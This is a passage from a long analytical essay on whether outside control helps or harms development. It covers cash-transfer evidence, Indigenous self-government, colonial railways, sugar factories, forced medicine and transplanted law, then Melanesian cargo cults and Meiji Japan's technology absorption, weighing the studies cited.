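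Alaska's oil dividend requires even less of its recipients. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received a yearly payment, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a synthetic Alaska built from data on other states. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people in work, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Their explanation is that some people work less, but residents spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs for others. In a remote Aboriginal community with one shop, most of that spending would go to suppliers elsewhere, so new local jobs would offset much less of any fall in work.

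Iran's payments were larger relative to people's incomes. In late 2010 the government cut fuel and bread subsidies and began giving most of the population monthly cash worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found in *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018) that adults generally did not work less. People in their twenties may have worked a little less, and some service workers seem to have worked more, perhaps because they put the cash into small businesses. But fuel and bread prices rose at the same time, so families gained less than the full payment.

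Unlike Australian unemployment benefits, all three payments let people keep the money when they take a job. The man in the earlier example lost $240 of his benefit by earning $400, while an Alaskan who finds work loses none of the dividend. (Many Gulf citizens, by contrast, have to hold a government job to get their share.) These cases therefore count against the idea that unearned money by itself makes people idle. They don't test Pearson's claim about communities where nearly everyone lives on benefits, because most recipients had other income.

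### Does self-government help?

If outside control is part of the problem, communities that run their own affairs should do better. The best-known evidence is *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), in which the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde studied nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. More than half had no youth suicides between 1987 and 1992, while a few had extremely high rates.

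Chandler and Lalonde checked each community for six signs of control over its own life: self-government, a long-standing land claim, buildings for cultural use, and control of schools, of health services, and of police and fire services. Communities with self-government had about 18 youth suicides a year per 100,000 young people, compared with about 121 in the others. Communities with all six signs had no youth suicides, while the rate in those with none of the signs was about 138.

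The pattern is striking, but it rests on small numbers. At the higher rate of 121, a community with 100 young people would average fewer than one suicide in six years and have nearly an even chance of none. The causation may also run the other way, since a community in crisis would struggle to take over a school or pursue a land claim. Chandler and Lalonde found a similar pattern in later years, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't establish what caused the pattern.

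Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt reached a similar conclusion about American reservations in *Where's the Glue?* (2000) and other work. They found that tribes did better economically when they made their own decisions and when their governments matched their ideas of legitimate authority. The White Mountain Apache, for example, ran successful businesses under a strong central government of the kind they were used to. The Oglala Sioux had a similar constitution, but it did not suit their tradition of dividing power, and they remained very poor. These cases are suggestive, but it is easy to conclude that a government fits a culture when you already know it succeeded.

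Christian Dippel's *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (2014) offers a better test. In the nineteenth century the United States government put several independent bands together on some reservations but not on others. More than a century later, income per person was about 30% lower on the mixed reservations, even among reservations of the same tribe. Dippel also used old mining rushes to check that the mixed reservations had not simply been worse off to begin with, since the rushes had made officials more eager to combine bands and free up land. He thinks the old divisions still make these places harder to govern. Missions in Cape York also settled different clans together, so Martin's doubts about who has authority there probably apply even if the Australian government hands over all the power it has.

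Comparing Cape York with the Northern Territory also suggests that it matters who controls restrictions on welfare spending, not only whether they exist. In Cape York, elders restricted the spending of a few people whom they had met, and many residents came to support the scheme. In the Territory, the federal government applied restrictions to everyone, and babies were born smaller. The two studies measured different things, so this comparison is far from proof.

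Pearson's explanation still has some force. Aboriginal people in Cape York, including several leaders who had no reason to flatter him, gave Rothwell a similar account of welfare and the loss of respect. The poverty trap is real, and I expect it does more harm where hardly anyone has a job to set an example. But most of what Pearson objects to comes from how governments designed the payments and who made the decisions. A government could let people keep more of what they earn, pay for useful local work and give elders more power without making anybody's income less secure.

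## Did institutions and railways imposed under colonial rule take root?

Colonial governments took outside control much further than any Australian welfare scheme. They decided where the railways went, which laws applied and sometimes who had to accept an injection. Some of what they imposed has lasted. Railways and factories left the places around them richer for generations, in some cases long after they closed. Laws and other institutions lasted best where local people had their own reasons to use them. But so much of this came with conquest and forced labour that we can learn little from it about what people lose when somebody else builds their country.

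### Railways in India and Ghana

Before the railways, bullocks carried most of India's inland trade and covered at most 30 km a day. Trains could cover 600 km a day and carried goods for much less. The first line opened in 1853, and by 1930 British India had 67,247 km of track. Using colonial records from 235 districts, Donaldson (2018) estimated in *Railroads of the Raj* that the arrival of a line raised real agricultural income by 16%. About half of the gain came from trade, because farmers could concentrate on the crops that suited their land and buy the rest from elsewhere.

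The estimate would be too high if the government had routed railways through districts that were about to prosper anyway, but its main motive was military. In 1853 Lord Dalhousie, who headed the colonial government, made the case for a national network in a document that mentioned military advantages on virtually every page. Donaldson also looked at more than 40,000 km of lines that engineers surveyed in detail but nobody built. Districts along those routes showed no gain, which suggests that the railways caused the gains in the districts that got them.

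The nationalist historian Romesh Dutt complained in 1904 that railways "did not add to the produce of the land". Donaldson's result counts against this claim, although it measures only income per acre and doesn't show how landlords, tenants and tax collectors divided the money. Indians gained less skill from the railways than they might have. The workshop at Ajmer built a locomotive in 1895, but the railways kept importing nearly all their locomotives, mostly from Britain, until independence. The government had promised British investors a return of about 5%, and Indian taxpayers made up the difference when the early lines earned less.

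In Ghana, the British built railways from the coast to the gold mines and to Kumasi, the capital of the Asante kingdom, which they had recently conquered. African farmers then planted cocoa near the tracks on their own initiative, and towns grew up around the trade. The railways collapsed after independence, so researchers can check whether the gains depended on the trains. Jedwab and Moradi (2016), in *The Permanent Effects of Transportation Revolutions in Poor Countries*, followed railways and cities over more than a century and found that economic activity is still concentrated along the old lines, even though new roads reached many other places.

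### How a town outlives its railway

Suppose two villages have equally good land, and a surveyor puts a railway station in one of them. Traders and labourers move there until it has 5,000 people, while the other village still has 500. Then the railway closes. A baker who needs 1,000 customers to cover his costs can open only in the first village. A bus company chooses it for the same reason, and the health ministry puts a clinic where the buses go. Each arrival gives others a reason to come, so the town survives without the railway.

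Towns outside the colonies have also outlasted the transport that created them. VoxEU's *How colonial railroads defined Africa's economic geography* points out that many American cities began where obstacles stopped river traffic, and they are still there although river transport hardly matters now. A colonial railway could have an especially large effect because most Africans were farmers and there were few existing towns to compete with the new ones.

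A railway town can prosper even if none of its residents chose the site, learned to run a train or gained a say in government. A foreign surveyor's decision can influence where a country's towns are for a century without giving its people more control over anything. A town's prosperity also doesn't prove that the country gained, since some of the town's people and businesses might have done just as well elsewhere.

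Governments can also prolong an early advantage. Elise Huillery's *History Matters* (2009) finds that districts of French West Africa that received more colonial investment still have better outcomes, mainly because they kept getting more money. Early spending on schools affects education today more than it affects health. In *The Impact of European Settlement within French West Africa*, she argues that districts hostile to colonial rule attracted fewer Europeans and less investment, and are worse off today partly for that reason.

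Local taxpayers funded nearly all the costs of colonial rule in French West Africa, including these investments and the salaries of French officials. In *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*, Opalo quotes Huillery's later finding that France devoted an average of only 0.29% of its public spending to colonising the region between 1844 and 1957.

### Java's sugar factories

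From the early 1830s to the 1870s, the Dutch in Java ran 94 water-powered sugar factories and forced more than 10,000 villages to grow cane for them. At its peak, this system provided over a third of the Dutch government's revenue.

Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, tested whether Dutch sugar factories changed the places around them or the Dutch had just picked good sites. Each factory needed a river, enough land for cane, and some distance from other factories. Many arrangements would have met those conditions, so Dell and Olken generated 1,000 of them and compared the real sites with these alternatives. People who live within a few kilometres of a former factory consume about 10% more than people more than 10 km away, and are more likely to work in manufacturing or retail.

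Most of the sugar industry had gone by then, having collapsed in the Great Depression. The comparison also leaves out old factories with a modern one nearby. But food processors had grown up around the cheap, low-grade sugar that the Dutch didn't export, and they stayed, as did the roads and railways. The benefit fades to nothing a few kilometres out and doesn't turn negative, so the factory towns probably didn't grow just at the expense of their immediate neighbours.

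The Dutch had too few officials to supervise the villages that had to grow cane, so they gave village heads more power over land and labour and paid them according to the harvest. The heads moved land into common ownership, where they could control it. In 1980 and 2003, these villages still had 10% to 15% more public land than villages just outside the system. Their people are also better educated, a difference that goes back to those born in the 1920s. A village that wanted a school then had to pay for the building itself, and Dell and Olken think income from the common land may have helped. If so, villagers used an arrangement meant for extraction to pay for schools they wanted.

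Dell and Olken say that these benefits do not make the Dutch sugar system in Java good for the people who lived under it, and that it probably did them great harm. Other forced labour left no such benefits. Dell found in 2010 that Peruvian districts subject to the mita, Potosí's labour draft, are poorer today than their neighbours. Sugar cane is heavy and spoils quickly, so the Dutch had to process it on the spot and build roads to the ports, an expense they would have avoided if they could. Silver came from one remote mine, and rubber from the Congo needed only cutting and drying. Java's long-run advantage seems to have depended on what sugar required.

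### When foreign laws work

Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson made the best-known argument that colonial institutions persist. In 2001 they proposed that Europeans settled where they had a good chance of surviving, and set up courts and property rights for themselves. Where disease made settlement too dangerous, Europeans built states designed to extract wealth. The three researchers used historical death rates among soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict how well 64 countries protected property in the late twentieth century. By their estimate, raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times richer.

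David Albouy objected in 2012 that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and his colleagues had assigned the others rates from elsewhere, sometimes on thin grounds. They had also mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with the much higher rates for soldiers on campaign. When Albouy corrected these problems, the link between death rates and property rights became too weak to support the conclusions. Acemoglu and his colleagues replied that he was discarding almost 60% of the sample, and that their result survived when they capped the most extreme death rates. The general idea remains plausible, but it would be unwise to rely on the sevenfold figure.

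Even if they are right, their success stories are a poor guide to whether a society can absorb institutions that outsiders impose. The courts and parliaments of Australia and Canada took root among settlers who had brought them from home. Indigenous people had little say in them for generations.

India offers a comparison without mass settlement. Indian princes governed about 45% of its territory under British supervision, and Britain ruled the rest directly. The directly ruled areas had more productive farms, but Britain had tended to annex the better land. To avoid this bias, Lakshmi Iyer in 2010 used a policy of Governor-General Dalhousie, who between 1848 and 1856 took over states whose princes died without a natural heir. Such deaths have little to do with soil quality. On this comparison, direct British rule left areas with fewer schools, health centres and roads after independence.

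The result rests on only a handful of states that changed hands this way. It also isn't evidence for self-government, because the princes didn't answer to their subjects. But they expected to pass their states on to their sons, and the British could depose a prince who governed very badly. Either of these might have given princes more reason to build schools than a district officer had, since he would move on in three years.

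Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard examined imported law more generally in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). Across 49 countries, they found that how a country had received its law mattered more than whether that law was English, French or German. Imported law worked better if the country had adapted it to local conditions, or if people already knew it. Where neither was true, the rule of law was weaker, and they called this the transplant effect.

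A new code might recognise only written land titles in a region where families take disputes to their elders. Few people would register their land, and fewer would go to court. Judges and lawyers would get little practice with the code, and nobody would press the government to fix its mistakes. It would stay on the books as another case of isomorphic mimicry. The same could happen to a foreign code that a government copied freely, so consent isn't enough. However, the "familiar" group includes countries where settlers brought their own law, which partly repeats the problem with Australia and Canada. Hindsight may also influence judgements about which countries adapted their law, as with the reservations Cornell and Kalt studied.

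An imposed institution can also last without working well. France and Britain divided Cameroon after the First World War, and the two parts kept separate school systems when they reunited in 1961. According to IEA's *Addressing the lingering effects of colonial influence on educational institutions*, Yannick Dupraz found that among people born after 1970, those from the formerly British part were more likely to have finished high school.

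### Medicine by force

French colonial medicine also had lasting effects in Cameroon and its neighbours. Between 1921 and 1956, medical teams went from village to village in five Central African territories to fight sleeping sickness, a deadly disease spread by tsetse flies. They forcibly examined and injected millions of people, often at gunpoint, as Lowes and Montero write in *Historical experiences and foreign aid efficacy*. The drugs could cause blindness, gangrene or death. According to STS Infrastructures' summary of Guillaume Lachenal's book *The Lomidine Files*, doctors got signed consent from French citizens before giving them one of these drugs but injected Africans without asking.

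Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, used military archives to work out how often colonial medical teams visited each area and compared this with modern health surveys. Children in the region have had about half of nine standard vaccines. Fifteen years of visits, the average for an area, lowers that share by 5.8 percentage points, or about half a vaccine per child. It also raises the share of people who refuse a free blood test for anaemia or HIV by 5.4 points. Only 4.8% of people in the region refuse the test.

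The teams might have gone more often to places that were already suspicious of outsiders, so Lowes and Montero used soil to predict where they went. Colonial doctors had noticed more sleeping sickness where people grew cassava, probably because soaking the roots brought growers close to the flies. Land that suits cassava better than millet therefore got more visits. Using only the visits that soil predicts, the estimated effects rise to 12.5 points for vaccines and 8.2 for refusals. Just across the old border in British Cameroon, where the French teams never went, the same soils have no link with either outcome.

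The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. If 15 years of visits is typical and raises refusals by 8.2 percentage points, then the 4.8% refusal rate implies a rate below zero in places with no visits, which is impossible. The World Bank's ratings of its own projects provide a useful check on the direction. Health projects did worse in areas with more visits, by about the difference between "moderately satisfactory" and "moderately unsatisfactory", while other projects did not.

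In the two countries with suitable data, people from areas the campaigns visited heavily trusted their neighbours, the police and local government as much as anyone else. The campaigns seem to have damaged trust in medicine specifically, and families may have passed on that distrust. In Cameroon, the experience of a person's ethnic group predicts refusal even when the person now lives among other groups.

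This is the clearest evidence in the colonial literature that forcing a supposed benefit on people can make them refuse a real one later. But refusing these drugs would often have been sensible. Lowes and Montero doubt that they worked, though sleeping sickness did become rare in Africa by the 1960s and the campaigns may have helped. The suspicion they left behind may have come more from the drugs' danger than from the use of force.

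### Reforms that lasted in Germany and Japan

Institutions imposed by a foreign power can last, as the French reforms in Germany did after Napoleon's fall. French armies occupied the Rhineland from 1794 until 1814. They ended the guilds' control of trades, abolished feudal dues and noble privileges, and introduced the French civil code. Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson found in 2011 that the parts of Germany the French had occupied and reformed went on to urbanise faster, especially after 1850.

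That delay is a weakness because a lot happened in between, and some of the occupied areas were also close to large coalfields. Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley argued in 2016 that the study got the dates of several reforms wrong and that French rule wasn't decisive for German industry. The fate of the civil code is easier to establish. Prussia took over most of the Rhineland in 1815 and wanted to bring in its own law. Rhineland lawyers and businessmen fought to keep the French code, even though they hadn't chosen it originally, and it stayed in force until 1900.

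Similarly, in occupied Japan, American officials drafted a new constitution in about a week in February 1946 and pressed the Japanese cabinet to accept it. It took effect in May 1947, and Japan went more than 75 years without amending it. The occupation also ordered a land reform that cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth by 1950.

The Japanese helped shape the reforms made under American occupation. Japanese negotiators insisted on a second chamber of parliament, and members of parliament added a right to a minimum standard of living to the constitution. Officials at the agriculture ministry had wanted land reform for years and wrote the first bill. Women had campaigned for the vote since the 1920s. Japan had held parliamentary elections since 1890, following its own reforms after 1868. Japanese ministries kept running the country under American orders.

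After the occupation ended in 1952, Japan could undo the reforms it didn't want. It put the police back under central control in 1954 and replaced elected school boards with appointed ones in 1956. Which reforms survived therefore depended partly on what Japan wanted, not only on how hard the Americans had pushed. The constitution is a partial exception. It survived partly because conservatives, who wanted to change it from the 1950s on, couldn't get the two-thirds of parliament needed to amend it. Germany and Japan both fit the transplant effect fairly well. They also suggest that people can come to accept an institution they never asked for as their own, provided they get the chance to reject it.

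### What Japan left in Korea and Taiwan

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 and Korea from 1910 as colonies, both until 1945. It built railways, surveyed land to tax it, spread better varieties of rice and opened primary schools. By 1944 about 71% of primary-age Taiwanese children were in school. Some historians see these changes as the start of the two countries' later success, which also involved a good deal of American aid.

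The political scientist Atul Kohli argued in 1994 that Japan left Korea with a state that could reach into every village and direct private business, and that Park Chung-hee's government later revived it. Stephan Haggard, David Kang and Chung-in Moon replied in 1997 that the upheavals after 1945 had broken most of the continuity with the colonial state. Japanese officials, who had held most of the senior posts, went home. The Korean War then destroyed much of what they had built, and Syngman Rhee's government in the 1950s didn't look much like a developmental state.

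North Korea is a further problem for Kohli's argument. It had the same colonial rulers and inherited most of the heavy industry, yet it is now far poorer than the South. Schools and a working bureaucracy were probably useful to South Korea and Taiwan, but what their own governments did with them mattered more. Japan also forced hundreds of thousands of Koreans to work in its mines and factories during the Second World War. Koreans who object to crediting Japan with the railways may accept every figure about them and still think that an account without this coercion leaves out what matters most.

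### Who built the railway?

Colonial subjects built much of this infrastructure. Indian and African workers laid the track, and their taxes helped pay for it, but they had no part in deciding whether to build it, where it should go or what it should carry. In the French Congo, where the sleeping sickness teams were also at work, France used forced labour to build the Congo–Océan railway between 1921 and 1934. Estimates of worker deaths start at around 14,000. If people in that region distrust public works today, the forced labour and deaths are enough to explain it without a theory about the value of self-reliance.

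Better statistics can't remove this difficulty. Donaldson compared districts with and without railways, but Britain ruled nearly all of them or supervised the princes who did. His method isolates the effect of the trains by holding colonial rule constant, so it can't show whether the same lines would have had a different effect if Indians had planned them. Lowes and Montero compared areas with more and fewer visits, but every visit brought both force and a dangerous drug. To find out what people lose by not building something themselves, we would need to compare two equally free societies with the same railway, one that designed it and one that bought it from abroad.

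## What were Melanesian cargo cults a response to?

Colonial rule also brought people goods that they never saw anyone make. In Melanesia, the islands of the southwest Pacific from New Guinea to Fiji, many villagers concluded that their ancestors had made these goods and that white people were stealing them. Outsiders called the resulting movements cargo cults. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) describes a typical one, in which a prophet brought messages from the spirits and villagers danced, marched or raised flags so that the cargo would come. The records are poor, but they suggest that people were reacting to being shut out of the wealth and the respect that went with it. Some also responded with practical reforms.

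### What the islanders saw

Most Melanesians lived in small villages, grew root crops and used tools of stone, wood and shell. Then ships began bringing steel axes, rice, cloth and tinned meat to a few white traders, officials and missionaries, who did no visible work to make any of it.

Suppose a plantation labourer cuts coconuts for a month and earns a few shillings. His employer hands a ship's captain a written note, and weeks later another ship brings a crate of tools. The labourer has seen the note and the crate, but not the mine, the steelworks or the bank. As far as he can tell, the writing produced the tools. Around 1945, villagers near Kainantu, in the New Guinea highlands, filled storehouses with stones and wood to represent goods, and with insect-marked leaves to represent letters. The engineer Ken Shirriff describes this in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025),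 and notes that Europeans had to ship complicated machines away for repair, which some villagers took as proof that Europeans hadn't made the machines.

Villagers had little chance of earning these goods. Planters took much of the best land, and until 1919 employers could legally flog their workers. The government of New Guinea charged a head tax, which most people could pay only by working for Europeans. According to a 1924 report, the tax's main purpose was to make them do this work. Paying it gave nobody a say in government, so the fiscal contract did not apply.

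The Pacific war made the contrast much sharper. Japan occupied much of the region in 1942, and more than 15,000 civilians died in Papua and New Guinea during the war. American forces then built a huge air and naval base beside Manus, an island north of New Guinea. *Like Fire* (Schwartz and Smith, 2021) reports that the islanders saw black American soldiers operating powerful machines, and that many concluded black New Guineans could live this way too.

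But the movements began long before the war. In 1919 people around Vailala, in Papua, were saying that all the flour, rice and tobacco belonged to New Guineans and that a ship would soon bring their dead relatives home with more.

### Five theories on the Madang coast

In *Road belong cargo* (1964), the anthropologist Peter Lawrence distinguished five successive beliefs about cargo in the Madang area of New Guinea between 1871 and 1950. At first people took a visiting Russian naturalist for a god. By the early twentieth century they said that a god had once offered their ancestors rifles and ships, but the ancestors had chosen bows and canoes.

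The third belief came from the missions. In this version, God gave cargo to Adam and Eve, took it away when they sinned, and later gave it back to Noah. Noah's son Ham then offended God, who sent him to New Guinea without cargo. The story explained why New Guineans were poor and suggested that they could get cargo by joining the church and worshipping properly. When years of worship brought none, some people decided that the missionaries had torn out the first pages of the Bible to hide the secret.

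The fourth belief mixed Christian figures with local gods. In 1942 a prophet called Tagarab taught that the Japanese soldiers were spirits of the dead who had come to free people from European rule. He said they would bring the cargo by air because Europeans were blocking the ships. The Japanese eventually shot him.

The last belief centred on Yali, who had served with the Australians during the war and seen Australian cities. He came home expecting the government to reward New Guineans for their help, and at first he promoted hard work and cooperation. On a visit to Port Moresby, the colonial capital, in late 1947, he found out that the rewards weren't coming. He also learned that many Europeans didn't believe in Adam and Eve, and concluded that the missionaries had lied. He then backed a revival of the old rituals, with flowers on tables and offerings to the ancestors, who were supposed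 to send money. In 1950 the government imprisoned him for several years.

People on the Madang coast kept revising their theory when it failed, which the word "cult" does not suggest. They still assumed that spirits were the source of the goods, but nobody had shown them a convincing alternative. In an account quoted by ZME Science, villagers clearing an airstrip told a visiting European that it was "to fly in your cargo and ours". They expected him to know the right way to ask God for it.

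### John Frum on Tanna

Tanna is an island in what is now Vanuatu, which Britain and France then ruled together. Presbyterian missionaries there had tried to stop men drinking kava, a mildly intoxicating drink that helped them commune with their ancestors. In the late 1930s people began to speak of a figure called John Frum, who told them to return to their original lands, drink kava and dance. He also said black and white people would change places and Americans would send help.

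Families left the mission villages. Many spent their money quickly or threw it into the sea, because John Frum's followers expected new money to replace it. The government arrested and deported the leaders, but the movement continued. In 1942 American forces arrived and built bases in the islands, so Frum's followers had some reason to think the prophecy had come true.

Marching and flags became part of the ritual. On 15 February 1957 the leaders raised two red flags that had come from American ammunition dumps, and followers still celebrate the date. The broadcaster David Attenborough asked one leader if 19 years was a long time to wait for John Frum, and the leader answered that Christians had been waiting two thousand years for Christ.

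People on Tanna began their cargo cult by bringing back kava and dancing, which missionaries had tried to abolish. They were taking back control of their customs, and a desire for goods doesn't explain why they started there. Lindstrom reports that their talk of cargo later shifted from money and goods to local autonomy, and then to development projects.

### Politics, reasoning or respect?

Peter Worsley, a British anthropologist, interpreted the movements as early anti-colonial politics in *The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957). Melanesian villages had often been enemies, and a prophet could unite them because his message came from a power above any one clan. According to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Worsley saw the movements as an embryonic form of class struggle. There is good evidence for the political part of his interpretation. Followers of Mambu, a prophet in the Madang area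 in the 1930s, expected to stop paying head taxes. In the British Solomon Islands, people took $3,000 to an American army camp and asked the soldiers to drive out the British.

Oppression does not fully explain the cults, however, because people in similar circumstances reacted differently. In 1954 the anthropologist Theodore Schwartz studied a movement on Manus that had split individual villages. Smith (2025), in *Paliau Movement*, reports that existing social divisions explained who joined much better than wealth or beliefs did.

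Lawrence started from what people on the Madang coast already believed about wealth. They believed a good garden needed both work and the right ritual, and they attributed new knowledge to spirits, not to inventors. They could therefore reasonably suppose that a steel axe came from a god and that Europeans knew the ritual for getting one. This explains why people turned to religion, but not why they were so angry.

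Kenelm Burridge, who worked near Madang in the 1950s, thought people there mainly wanted white people to treat them as moral equals. Australians mostly treated them as animals or children. His view helps explain why the goods mattered so much. On Manus, for example, people took good fortune as a sign that someone was morally upright, so white people's wealth could seem to show that everyone else was less upright. In 1972 Yali asked the biologist Jared Diamond why white people had so much cargo and New Guineans so little. Diamond answered with a book about geography, but the anthropologists Frederick Errington and Deborah Gewertz later argued that Yali had really been asking why white people didn't treat New Guineans as equals.

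Treating the cargo as merely a symbol would be a mistake, though. In *'Cargo Cults', Chance, and Conspiracy*, Smith (2021) reports that Schwartz answered anthropologists who do this by saying that people would have been grievously disappointed if the ancestors had come back empty-handed in 1954.

### A planter's word and a policeman's records

The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in November 1945, in the colonial magazine *Pacific Islands Monthly*. The writer of the article, a long-time white resident, feared that liberal policies and mission teaching about equality would unsettle the local people. Anthropologists soon adopted the term and also applied it to earlier movements. One survey counted 185 such movements. Lindstrom argues that the label reveals more about the people who use it than about Melanesians, and that Westerners enjoy these stories because they too always want things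 they can't have.

That last idea is hard to test, but he is right that the label was politically useful to officials, who could treat a demand for self-rule as a delusion. Some applied it to Maasina Rule, a movement in the Solomon Islands that the anthropologist Roger Keesing and others regard as mainly nationalist. Other anthropologists defend the term because many of the movements did have features in common, including prophets, a belief in returning ancestors and hopes of cargo.

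Officials, missionaries, planters and journalists wrote most of the early accounts. A government anthropologist investigated the events at Vailala in 1922, about three years after the first reports. Officials could jail people for six months for cargo activity, so witnesses had reason to keep quiet. Later researchers spent much longer in the villages, but people hid things from them too. The anthropologist Margaret Mead lived on Manus for months in 1953 without learning that some of her neighbours were holding séances to bring back the dead.

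### Why Feynman's story misleads

Most people know cargo cults from a 1974 speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. He described islanders who built runways and a wooden hut, where a man sat wearing pieces of wood as headphones and waited for planes to land. He used "cargo cult science" to mean research that looks scientific but lacks something essential.

Shirriff found little evidence for this picture. Islanders expected ships much more often than planes, and he found only a few reliable reports of model aircraft. He suspects the picture comes from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 documentary that probably staged some of its scenes. A Los Angeles cinema showed it two months before the speech, though Shirriff admits he can't prove that Feynman saw it. Many of the photographs online are fakes, including one of a straw plane from a Japanese festival.

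Some imitation did take place. In 1943 a patrol in New Guinea found a bamboo "wireless house" 42 feet across, with a rope aerial. But the villagers had built it to hear news of the return of Jesus, who they believed would give them weapons to overthrow white rule. Feynman's version leaves out the religion, the grievance, and the damage some movements did to their own followers, who killed their pigs or abandoned their gardens and then went hungry.

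Clearing a runway could also be sensible. In 1966 the Miyanmin people of New Guinea cut an airstrip out of the forest with hand tools, and Baptist missionaries began landing there every month with medicine and goods for a store. An anti-corruption commission that never prosecutes anyone fits Feynman's description of a cargo cult better than many of the Melanesian movements. Lindstrom, in *Even More Strange Stories of Desire*, calls the phrase "cargo cult" a "useful literary cudgel" for bloggers.

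### Paliau's New Way

On Manus, people responded to the same wealth by reorganising their society. Paliau Maloat, a former police sergeant with no formal schooling, came home in October 1946 and proposed what he called the New Way. He wanted people from hostile groups to live together in larger villages, men and women to be equals, and everyone to pool money for new businesses. He also wanted to end the huge exchanges of food and valuables at marriages. Elders took young workers' wages to pay for these exchanges, but Paliau had seen that white people used their savings to produce more wealth.

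Many people followed him. They built new villages laid out in neat rows and met twice a day, deciding everything from fishing trips to child care by a show of hands. Paliau pressed the Australian administration for an elected local council and became its first president in 1950. *The Paliau Movement* (Kais, 1998) dates the council to 1951 and reports that a cooperative for selling copra (dried coconut) and a trade store soon followed. Paliau later served two terms in the colony's House of Assembly.

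The people of Manus directed this change themselves, choosing what to copy and giving up customs of their own to do it. But it was never purely secular. Paliau said that Jesus had shown him the New Way in a dream. In early 1947 a man named Wapei announced that the dead would return with cargo within days, and people in several villages stopped fishing and threw their belongings into the sea. Wapei had asked his brothers to kill him if he was wrong, and one of them did so when the second promised Sunday passed. Smith thinks such hopes were probably essential to Paliau's success, a point Mead missed in her account of a modernising movement.

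### When people can't see where wealth comes from

If people can't find out how others get rich, and can't join them, they are likely to make up an explanation and demand a share. The Australians gave a medal to a Manus veteran called Sayau, but nobody properly explained it to him, so he threw it away. He thought they were either hiding its meaning or giving him something worthless instead of the payment he expected. He was wrong about the medal, but his suspicion was reasonable in general, because colonial governments had taught New Guineans very little about how the white economy worked.

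Hidden wealth and denied access can't be the whole cause, because colonised people elsewhere faced both without expecting ships full of cargo from their ancestors. In Melanesia, both also occurred alongside forced labour, jail and war, so the records can't show how much each mattered.

Paliau's career suggests that real access to power can make a leader less likely to turn to prophecy. In 1954, when another movement to bring back the dead threatened his plans for a larger council, he met its followers and persuaded them to give it up. After he lost his seat in the assembly in 1972 and most of his other offices the next year, he turned to prophecy and eventually called himself the last prophet of the world. One man's life is weak evidence, and old age may have played a part.

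Knowing what to do wasn't enough without the means to do it. Kampo, a village leader in the interior of Manus, wanted his people to grow coconuts for sale. But he understood that the trees took about eight years to mature, his village was too small to clear enough forest, and people would have to carry the crop to the coast over steep clay trails. In the end he could only persuade them to adopt a few European habits, such as eating at tables decorated with flowers in beer bottles. Officials at Vailala had listed such tables among the signs of madness in 1919.

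## Why did Meiji Japan absorb Western technology faster than Qing China?

In the 1850s Japan and China, unlike Kampo's village on Manus, had tax revenue, educated officials and plenty of skilled artisans, and they could choose which foreign machines to buy and whom to hire to run them. They made similar choices at first, but by 1895 Japan had beaten China in a war and was industrialising much faster. The best explanation is that Japan's government raised more money and used it to spread technical knowledge among private citizens, while Qing officials kept most of their knowledge inside state arsenals. China's shipyards were probably at least as good as Japan's until the late 1880s, so the older view that China refused to learn fits the evidence badly.

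### Similar threats, similar purchases

Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and in 1860 British and French troops drove the emperor from Beijing. American warships forced Japan to admit foreigners in 1854 and to open to Western trade in 1858. Both governments had to sign "unequal treaties", which limited their tariffs and exempted Western residents from local courts. Both then bought guns and hired Western engineers to set up dockyards.

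China was in worse shape, though. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war, killed tens of millions of people, whereas Japan's clashes with Western navies were brief. In 1868 a group of samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and began to govern in the name of the Emperor Meiji, who gave his name to the period up to 1912. Japan's reformers therefore ran the state, but the Qing dynasty survived, so China's reformers had to work under a court that didn't fully trust them.

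### Hiring foreigners in order to replace them

In 1871 the new Japanese government sent the Iwakura Mission, a group of about 100 officials and students, to America and Europe for two years. It included several of the most powerful men in the country. The government also hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who worked for about four years each on average, according to *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025). They were expensive. The British director of the mint earned 1,045 yen a month when Japan's head of government earned 800.

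These salaries gave the government a reason to train replacements. At the Imperial College of Engineering, a young Scot, Henry Dyer, ran courses taught in English and sent students on long internships in mines and companies. Tatsuno Kingo graduated in the first class in 1879, trained in London, and in 1884 took over from the British professor who had taught him architecture. The number of foreigners on the government payroll fell from around 500 in the mid-1870s to under 200 a decade later.

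The government built model factories too. The best known is the Tomioka silk mill, which opened in 1872 with French machinery and a French manager. Recruitment was difficult at first because of a rumour that the French drank blood, apparently based on their red wine. Women who trained there went home to teach at other mills, and the French staff had left by 1876. Private mill owners couldn't afford Tomioka's iron and brass, so many built simpler versions with wood and pottery. In the 1880s the government began selling its factories and mines, many of which lost money, and Mitsui bought Tomioka in 1893. Ma (2004), in *Why Japan, Not China, Was the First to Develop in East Asia*, sees these sales as a signal to investors that private firms would lead Japan's industrialisation.

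Japan made elementary school compulsory in 1872, although most parents at first refused to send their children. In 1874 about 40% of boys and 15% of girls attended. By 1890 about 91% of boys and 72% of girls were enrolled.

A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of this. It replaced a tax on the harvest with a yearly charge of 3% of the land's assessed value. A farmer with land assessed at 100 yen owed 3 yen every year, whether his crop sold for 12 yen or 6. The government could now plan its budget, but farmers bore the risk of bad harvests and low prices. By 1884 Japan collected about eight times as much tax per person as China.

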